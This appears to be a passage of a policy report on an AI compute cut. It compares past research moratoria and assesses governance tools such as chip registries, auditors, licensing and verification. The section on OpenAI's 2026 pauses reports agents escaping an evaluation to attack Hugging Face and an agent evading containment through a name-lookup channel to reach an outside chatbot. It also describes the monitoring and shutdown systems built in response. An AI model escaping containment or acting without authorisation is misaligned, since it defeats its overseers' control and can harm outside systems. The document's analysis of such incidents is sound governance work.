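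Amodei and Lifland may disagree less about the value of a year or two than about what should happen afterward. In the rough calculation from Gan's scenario, a two-year compute cut that protects safety research lowers the risk from 75 percent to just under 30. That would be a very large improvement, but resuming the race at that level of risk would still be far too dangerous.

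## Past moratoria: what was done with the time

Biologists, the nuclear powers, the American government and OpenAI have all halted some dangerous work and later resumed it. What they did with the time is some guide to how much Buterin's "wartime mode" might achieve. None of them lost a general input such as compute, so we can't use these cases to estimate how far the cut would slow AI. They are better evidence of how much people get done during a pause and what their rivals do in the meantime.

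### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus could escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments that put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

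The pause lasted seven months. Other gene-splicing continued, including work at Stanford on fruit fly DNA. The letter had also called for an international conference, and in February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California. The organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Within four days the participants agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and that a few experiments should still wait.

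One of the precautions was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Some participants expected to have them within weeks, but the geneticist Roy Curtiss and colleagues needed about a year to breed a suitable strain. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, did not issue the detailed rules until June 1976, sixteen months after the conference.

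Scientists seem to have respected the pause almost everywhere, and the field grew quickly afterwards. In 1978 the company Genentech and its academic partners made human insulin in bacteria, ahead of a rival team from Harvard. The Harvard team wanted to use the natural human gene, which required the strictest containment, so it flew to a British military laboratory to do the work. Genentech's side had built its gene chemically, which the rules restricted much less.

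The best test of the original fear came only in 1979, when NIH scientists reported that they had put DNA from a mouse cancer virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them in a high-security laboratory. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. To learn this, the scientists had to do one of the experiments that Berg's committee had asked everyone to postpone. Alignment researchers face the same problem when they have to build a flawed frontier model to study it.

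The biologists had an easier task than AI companies would. Most of them worked in universities on public money, many knew one another, and nobody yet had a product to sell, so they lost little by waiting seven months.

### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

Public alarm about radioactive fallout pushed the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union into talks on a test ban in 1958. The Americans and British stopped testing on October 31, the day the talks opened in Geneva, and the Soviet Union stopped after two more tests in early November. President Eisenhower had offered to stop for one year, with possible extensions, and the moratorium lasted almost three years. France, which had made no commitment to stop testing, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

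The moratorium covered only explosions. Laboratories kept designing weapons and factories kept building them, and the American stockpile grew from about 7,000 warheads at the end of 1958 to about 22,000 at the end of 1961. Los Alamos also secretly carried out about 35 experiments, each with a nuclear yield equivalent to less than a pound of TNT, to check that an accident could not set off a warhead. American officials judged these experiments too small to count as tests.

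Meanwhile, the negotiators drafted much of a treaty but could not agree on inspections. They needed a way to tell underground explosions from earthquakes, so the American government spent heavily on seismology and began setting up a worldwide network of standard instruments.

In July 1961 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told weapons scientists to prepare to resume testing, over the objections of physicist Andrei Sakharov. The Soviet government announced at the end of August that it would resume tests, and exploded the first bomb on September 1. By early November it had carried out nearly 60 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, at 50 megatons. The United States tested underground two weeks after the first Soviet explosion, but needed until April 1962 to resume tests in the atmosphere. President Kennedy accused the Soviet Union of preparing in secret while it negotiated, and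 said the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

By the Arms Control Association's count, the United States and the Soviet Union carried out 244 nuclear tests in the last four months of 1961 and all of 1962. They had carried out none from the start of 1959 until then, so 244 is also their total for 1959 to 1962. At the 1957 rate, they would have carried out 192 tests in those four years. At the average rate for 1957 and 1958, they would have carried out 318, but that rate is inflated because both sides hurried to test before the moratorium. The later tests therefore made up for most of those missed during the moratorium, and perhaps all of them.

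The number of tests is only a rough measure of progress in weapons, but it shows how fast work can pick up again when designers have spent three years producing things to test. Catch-up growth after a compute cut is the same effect, though AI developers would have less ready to try, because weapons designers kept their staff, factories and computers.

A treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water followed in August 1963. It avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests legal, and the United States and the Soviet Union carried out hundreds more. Negotiators had a draft and better instruments from the moratorium, but the treaty came only after the burst of testing and the Cuban missile crisis.

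### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, for example to find out which mutations would let it spread between people. In January 2012, after two teams had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, about 40 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work. They resumed the work a year later.

The White House imposed a pause of its own in October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more easily spread through the air between mammals, and asked scientists who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. Surveillance and most vaccine research continued, as did work that other countries or private donors paid for. The pause at first affected 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted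 10 of them.

The NIH hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to compare the risks and benefits. Its report ran to more than a thousand pages but relied on sparse data about how often laboratory workers make mistakes. A federal advisory board made its recommendations in May 2016, nineteen months into the pause. The government took another nineteen months to turn them into a review system, and lifted the pause in December 2017.

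Experiments did not surge afterward. The new review panel considered only a handful of projects in its first five years. It approved two influenza projects in 2018, but the public did not learn about them until 2019. Critics objected that the panel worked in private and defined risky research too narrowly. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and told officials to write a new policy.

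As in the compute cut, the government withheld an input, here money, rather than banning the experiments. But only a small group of projects in one country lost funding. Researchers could work on something else in the same laboratory, so they had little work to hold until the pause ended.

### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) says the pause began in late July.

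Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and the largest planned run was still on hold when the two weeks ended. The company had also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then let projects resume once they met new security requirements, and moved safety and alignment projects to the new systems first. A government could copy that order if it wanted a compute cut to slow safety research less than capability research.

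OpenAI used the time to isolate its experiments better and to monitor many more of them. Staff must now pause an activity if an alarm suggests a critical breach and they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for how much research it lost.

OpenAI's models kept getting more capable. On September 1, the company's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as OpenAI's first model with critical cyber capability, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance.

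On September 20, an agent doing a search task got around the new controls. It had access to the service that turns website names into network addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the agent ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and running them with tools, until October 1. ChatGPT and the service for developers stayed open, as 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports, so the company kept its income.

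This time OpenAI set itself a narrow task. Kahn reports that it would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own systems to look for others. In eleven days it blocked the escape route at two independent points. It abandoned the training run involved and planned a new one with more alignment work. On September 28 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a first set of guidelines. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about how risky a system is. The aviation and nuclear industries already use them. The guidelines describe safety cases as an "aspirational north star", so the company restarted training before it had a finished one.

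Frontier training resumed without internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the whole system in November, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives the details. Three layers of isolation separate models in training from the internet, and OpenAI's strongest models constantly try to break through them. A model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. A central system called Control Room can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers' own program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, output from frontier models stops too.

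The 35 seconds are counted from when somebody gives the order. In September, most of the two and a half hours passed because the automatic order failed and nobody gave one by hand, so a faster switch would have solved only part of the problem. OpenAI announced Control Room on November 9, almost six weeks after training resumed. The company used the pause for an urgent repair and built at least some of the larger improvements while it was training again.

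Nearly all of these improvements concern containment and monitoring. OpenAI did extend its existing alignment methods to more stages of training, but 日本時事新聞 reports that, in OpenAI's view, alignment alone can't yet be relied on to prevent harm during research. Eleven days is too short to expect an alignment breakthrough, and the two pauses provide no evidence that a longer pause would produce one. They do provide evidence that a company can improve its security quickly when it stops and concentrates on that.

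It is hard to tell how far the two pauses delayed OpenAI's releases, because the company has published no schedule that would show the effect. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that people had expected GPT-6.1 Astra in October. But OpenAI held it back on September 28 because the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks and the company was worried about unauthorised actions, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Other releases soon followed. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists safety documentation for GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26 and the launch of GPT-6 Cyber on November 5. The pauses lasted about 25 days in total and probably delayed the affected training by at least that much, since some projects stayed on hold longer.

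OpenAI's competitors mostly carried on. Anthropic argued that its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze the settings of some training environments and suspended non-essential training. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A company can pause alone for a few weeks while its competitors continue, but over two years it would lose its place at the frontier.

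OpenAI's pauses are an imperfect model for the compute cut because the company kept its chips and could use them to serve customers or do permitted research. It also decided for itself when the problem was solved.

### Tasks and deadlines

Pauses tend to last longer than people intend, unless the people who pause can also finish the job themselves.

| Pause | Intended length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|
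| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Until a conference early the next year | 7 months |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | One year, renewable | 2 years 10 months |
| Bird flu research, 2012 | 60 days | 1 year |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Until the government had a new policy | 3 years 2 months |
| OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Announced only afterwards | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Until the company had tested its repairs | 11 days |

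The biologists at Asilomar had one question to answer by a set date, and OpenAI had a gap to close in its own systems. The gain-of-function reviewers had to decide, with no deadline, which research was worth the risk of a pandemic, and the nuclear powers had to reach an agreement with an enemy. Aligning AI and setting international rules for it are much more like the last two tasks, so a deadline alone would not make a compute cut productive.

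Even the biologists' success took longer than seven months. The NIH rules came 23 months after Berg's letter, and the gain-of-function policy took 38 months. A one-year compute cut would have ended before either set of rules was ready, and a two-year cut would have ended one month after the NIH rules. New laws and verification schemes for AI would therefore need a lot of preparation before a cut began.

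A cut could also run past its promised end date, because the chips would stay off if the three bodies that control Buterin's lock could not agree on the conditions for restarting. That would protect against a premature restart, but investors and chipmakers, who have to plan for the end date, would find it less believable.

### Preparation during a pause

The Soviet government was able to prepare its tests in secret in less than two months because its designers had been working openly for almost three years. The moratorium allowed that work, so catching violators would not have removed this advantage.

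AI developers would be in a similar position during a compute cut. They could stockpile chips, plan training runs and collect data without breaking any rule. But the lock would add a barrier that the test moratorium lacked, because a government that changed its mind would have to defeat the lock or get new signatures before it could switch its locked chips back on.

But if a government did restart its chips, other governments might not notice for some time. In 1961, other countries could detect a large Soviet nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away. A training run produces no such signal. Even with unmistakable evidence that the Soviet Union had resumed testing, the United States needed almost eight months to resume its own atmospheric tests.

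## Governance that could be built within one to two years

Officials took 23 months to write rules for recombinant DNA and 38 months for gain-of-function research, so governments that started work only when compute was cut would probably finish too late. By late 2026, some of the work on AI governance had begun. Companies were hiring outside auditors, the European Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models, and the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for AI incidents. Older institutions give a rough idea of how long the rest might take.

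| Institution | Starting point | In operation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents | Chernobyl, April 1986 | October 1986 | 6 months |
| Hotline between Washington and Moscow | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | August 1963 | 10 months |
| American system for reporting aviation incidents | Airliner crash, December 1974 | April 1976 | 16 months |
| Permits for private nuclear power stations in the US | New law, August 1954 | May 1956 | 20 months |
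| Outside audits of American companies' financial controls | New law, July 2002 | November 2004 | 27 months |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Eisenhower's proposal, December 1953 | July 1957 | 3 years 7 months |
| Vela satellites for detecting nuclear tests | Research programme, 1959 | October 1963 | 4 years |
| European powers over general-purpose AI models | Draft law, April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |

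Governments moved fastest when they only had to pass on information through an existing organisation, such as the IAEA, which was almost thirty years old when the Chernobyl reactor exploded. New equipment, new bodies and detailed new laws took much longer. The table leaves out the institutions that governments tried to build but never finished, so it makes the process look quicker than it is.

### Registering and locating chips

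A chip registry would list who owns each AI chip and where it is. Chipmakers' sales records would supply most of the entries. To check a chip's listed location, a server at a known location would send the chip a signed message and time its reply. The reply time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

AI chips are easier to track because their supply chain is so concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, according to a United Nations briefing (2025). In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says it thinks investigators could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, since most are in giant data centres that are hard to hide and customer records would lead to most of the others. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the Commerce Department to keep a chip registry and Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which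 would require location checks. The bill had not become law by late 2026, and no international registry existed.

A registry needs no new technology, so governments could probably compile a first version within a year, but closing its gaps would be harder. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that smuggled chips leave no formal records, that armies may refuse to declare theirs, and that countries expecting restrictions may stockpile chips beforehand. Governments would also learn little from a list of owners about who rents the chips. For example, the Institute for Progress reports that the White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips in Thailand through a cloud service.

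Even a small amount of hidden compute would matter during a cut. If 1.5 percent of the world's compute stayed hidden and the rest fell by 90 percent, the hidden chips would supply 13 percent of all usable compute. With a 99 percent cut, they would supply 60 percent.

### Auditors and evaluators

In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January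 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Evaluators who work inside a company can see more than auditors who visit. Amodei wants them to have employee-like access, and Anthropic has begun working with some. During a compute cut, they could check whether a company was protecting compute for safety research, which Buterin's lock can't do.

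In a framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) also asks governments to legally require frontier developers to test their most capable models and bring in outside evaluators. Developers would have six months after the rules take effect to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, The Decoder reports. The framework includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies can't pick the most lenient.

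Finding enough qualified evaluators will probably take longer than writing the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed American framework under which CAISI, the government's testing centre, would evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would have little effect unless CAISI had enough staff and tools. The framework also relies on private assessors, an industry that would have to start from scratch. A government team might be faster and more independent than private assessors, since there are only about five frontier companies to cover. The Institute for Progress recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI and has previously suggested a staff of 184.

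A one-year cut would be long enough to put evaluators inside every frontier company. Agreeing on what they should test and what counts as failing would take longer. When Congress required accounting firms to audit companies' financial controls, the first of those audits came 27 months later, even though the firms had been auditing companies for generations.

### Thresholds and licences

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission to train or use a model above some level of compute, capability or risk. The closest law in force is the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). But the Act doesn't require developers to get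 a licence to train a model, and The Next Web has also reported that some lawyers think its research exemption covers internal testing.

Laws can be delayed even after they pass. In July 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The first of those duties had been due in August 2026, so the delay of 16 months is longer than a one-year compute cut.

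In November 2026, Amodei outlined a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects legislation to have a better chance after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though the White House may resist. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

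A licensing law also needs a threshold that officials can measure. Training compute is fairly easy to measure, but better algorithms keep making the same amount of compute more dangerous. A capability threshold would not become outdated as algorithms improve, but Barnett notes that clear red lines are hard to draw because benchmarks often miss important abilities. The Institute for Progress suggests that CAISI draft conditional guidelines in advance. Under these guidelines, a company that crossed a risk threshold would move staff and compute from automated AI research to safety work or serving customers. Companies and governments have not agreed on any such guidelines.

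The American government can already act quickly without a licensing law. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-2026 the government used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, with few rules and little transparency. Officials could impose similar orders at the start of a cut. Building a predictable licensing system would probably take most of a two-year cut, even if Congress passed the law in the first few months. American officials needed 20 months for the first nuclear power permits, which is encouraging, but they worked for an agency that had been running reactors for years.

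### Reporting incidents

Incident reporting is the measure most likely to be built within a year. Developers tell a government agency when a model escapes its controls or causes serious harm, and the agency warns everyone else who runs similar systems.

American law still has a large gap in incident reporting. According to the Institute for Progress, neither California's SB-53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed it anyway and, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes, also told the European Commission's AI Office. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require reports within 72 hours. Anthropic's framework would allow 15 days, which is a long time when agents can act within minutes.

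Governments would also have to share reports with one another. The hotline with China is a start, but it is of little use until both sides agree on what counts as an incident and how much they will reveal. After Chernobyl, countries settled similar questions in five months. But radioactive material had just crossed their borders, and a government can hide a misbehaving AI system more easily than fallout.

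### Checking another country's data centres

Verification lets countries check that others are keeping an agreement. Inspectors can already do some kinds of verification, but not the kinds that would allow a mild or narrowly targeted limit on AI.

| What inspectors want to know | How they could find out | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a large data centre exists | Satellite images, power supply, chip sales records | Available now |
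| Whether its chips are off | Visits to the site | Available now |
| Whether it is training models or serving customers | Meters that record power use, or repeating a sample of the computations | Not mature |
| Whether every computation follows agreed rules, without revealing secrets | Special hardware and a data centre that both sides trust | Needs years of development |

The Institute for Progress warns that "pacing" AI could become a euphemism for pausing it unless better tools arrive. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on these tools, and most of the promising ideas have no working prototype. A suitable test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, which a university group would struggle to afford but any government considering a worldwide compute cut could easily pay.

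*Introducing Plan A* says that the technology to monitor what data centres are doing could be ready in one to two years. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) were more cautious in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judging that countries could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps within a few. They deliberately assumed a hard case, in which developers could train large models across many small sites, algorithms would improve quickly, and even secret military systems might fall under the rules. An agreement that covered only the largest commercial sites would be easier to verify.

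Once invented, the tools would still have to be installed. Meters could go into existing data centres, and most AI compute sits in relatively few of them, so installation might take months. A mechanism inside the chip would spread only as new chips replaced or outnumbered old ones. If production kept growing 2.6-fold a year during a two-year cut and every new chip had the mechanism from the first day, about 85 percent of compute would have it by the end. If engineers needed the first year to finish the design, the share would be about 60 percent. If factories stopped making AI chips during the cut, the share would be zero.

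Meters and better inspections are therefore a realistic goal for a two-year cut. Secure checks inside most of the world's chips are realistic only if work on them is well advanced when the cut begins.

### An international body

On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Two days earlier, governments meeting in Geneva had agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons after thirteen years of discussion. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, so drafting alone would last as long as a two-year compute cut. Governments have not decided whether the text will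 be binding.

A treaty can also take years to come into force after countries sign it. Countries negotiated the ban on chemical weapons for more than a decade before signing it in 1993, and the ban and its inspectorate came into force four years later.

Two countries can move faster. The United States and Russia began talks on the New START nuclear treaty in spring 2009 and held the first inspections two years later. They had decades of practice inspecting each other's missiles, which the United States and China do not have for chips. Still, Plan A has the United States and China agree first, because they and their close partners control nearly all chip design and production, and everyone else joins later. Such an agreement is conceivable within a two-year cut, but a new UN agency with its own inspectors is very unlikely.

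### How governments could lose the option

These timetables matter more if governments have limited time to act. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later agreed that they should. The paper starts from a system in which countries forbid training above a certain amount of compute, gather chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that would make the limit useless. This works because training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, while running the finished model takes only a few.

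Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability, by 3- to 60-fold a year in the estimates that Barnett cites. In time, a cluster too small for inspectors to notice would be enough to train a dangerous model, and if a single consumer chip were ever enough, compute controls would no longer work. New methods for spreading one training run across many small sites would make the controls fail sooner.

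Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and that inspectors can reliably find any cluster of 1,000 or more. The table shows how many chips the same model would need after two years, given the same training time. As in the worked example, the compute cut slows algorithmic research 2.5-fold.

| Fall in compute needed per year | Chips needed after two years, no cut | Chips needed after a two-year cut |
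|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 11,000 | 42,000 |
| 10-fold | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| 60-fold | 28 | 3,800 |

The numbers are illustrative, and the 60-fold rate includes gains from copying better models. But they show that the cut has a benefit beyond its effect on the frontier. In all three cases, inspectors could still find the necessary cluster when the cut ended. Without the cut, they would be at the limit of what they could find in the middle case and far past it in the last.

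Some losses are harder to reverse than others. Barnett rates companies' political influence and countries' refusal to accept inspections as reversible, and the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse. Algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model are almost impossible to undo. People can't be made to forget an algorithm, and there is no known way to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted, since the weights of even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte.

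This complicates Buterin's plan to wait for signs of near-superintelligence. By then the dangerous model might already exist, and governments would have to control the chips that run it as well as those that train its successors. His lock would switch off most industrial chips used for either purpose during a cut, but it would not cover consumer hardware or help after the cut ended.

Barnett's definition of a dangerous model also includes any model that can substantially help build a more dangerous one. The paper treats existing systems as safe enough to keep running, but METR's estimate that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic makes that harder to assume. Part of the window for building governance may already have closed.

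The paper gives no date for the point of no return, because Barnett thinks nobody could recognise it in advance. Such an argument could justify drastic action at almost any time, including years too early. But the measures Barnett recommends would cost little compared with a cut. Governments would track chips, keep the supply chain concentrated, pay for monitoring technology, make companies report what their models can do, and begin talking to China. The argument is much stronger support for early preparation than for an early cut.

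### What has to exist before a cut

Some of the measures that a compute cut is supposed to allow time for would have to exist before the cut. Buterin's lock would have to be in nearly all new industrial chips for about two and a half years before it could remove 90 percent of compute. Governments would need to know which chips lacked the lock, and the United States and China would have to accept the three bodies whose signatures it requires. A chip registry and a basic agreement between the two countries therefore can't be counted as benefits of the extra time.

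More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies made a similar point in July 2026. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, stated that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international effort to build them. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi stresses that the employees were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown.

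A cruder cut would need less preparation. The United States and China could order their large data centres to switch off and let each other's inspectors confirm it. They would need an agreement and a list of sites, but no new chips. An even simpler measure would be to stop building AI chips and to stop building and maintaining the factories that make them. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian MPs that this would be the most robust option, according to openparliament.ca. It would prevent growth in compute but would not by itself reduce the compute developers already have.

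The two countries might agree to a 90 percent cut before they agree to a milder rule, because the cut is easier to verify. Inspectors can check today that a data centre is off, but they can't yet check that it is running only permitted work. A cut could hold the situation steady until they can, so developing verification tools should take priority during the cut. This is the best answer to the charge that the case for a cut is circular because countries able to agree on something so drastic could simply agree on a milder rule.

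Some of that work would be easier with the chips off. Technicians could install meters without interrupting customers, and evaluators could test models that were hardly changing. Governments could also make new safeguards a condition of getting compute back. Buterin's lock is badly suited to this because its signatures apply to every device, so the three bodies could not restore compute only to data centres that had installed meters. One country that refused the safeguards could keep everyone's chips off, or persuade the others to drop the condition.

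### Whether a cut would use up political will

The opposite worry is that the cut would use up the political support governments need for lasting rules. Barnett would let people keep using existing models under a system of restraint because that makes the restraint less of a burden. A compute cut would take away most of that use. Voters would notice slower services and higher prices immediately, but not a disaster that the cut had prevented. The Institute for Progress fears that public pressure after an AI crisis will produce badly designed measures, such as bans on data centres.

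The institute cites a Gallup poll in which a supermajority of Americans opposed having a data centre built in their area, and reports that fourteen states are considering moratoria. But opposing a nearby building is easier than giving up a service at work, so public support for a cut might not last beyond the first months.

Past crises suggest that governments can pass lasting rules as well as take emergency action if legislators move quickly. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on financial audits, eight months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt. An event alarming enough to make a compute cut possible would also create support for other measures. But the urgency could fade once the cut took effect, as it seems to have done during the pause on gain-of-function research. A fixed end date would restore some urgency, but only when too little time remained to draft a law or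 train inspectors.

Governments could reduce this risk by passing the rules together with the order for the cut. Draft bills such as the FRONTIER Act already exist, and Amodei's outline could be turned into one. If lawmakers waited until the cut was under way, they would be asking people who were impatient to have AI back to accept further limits on it.
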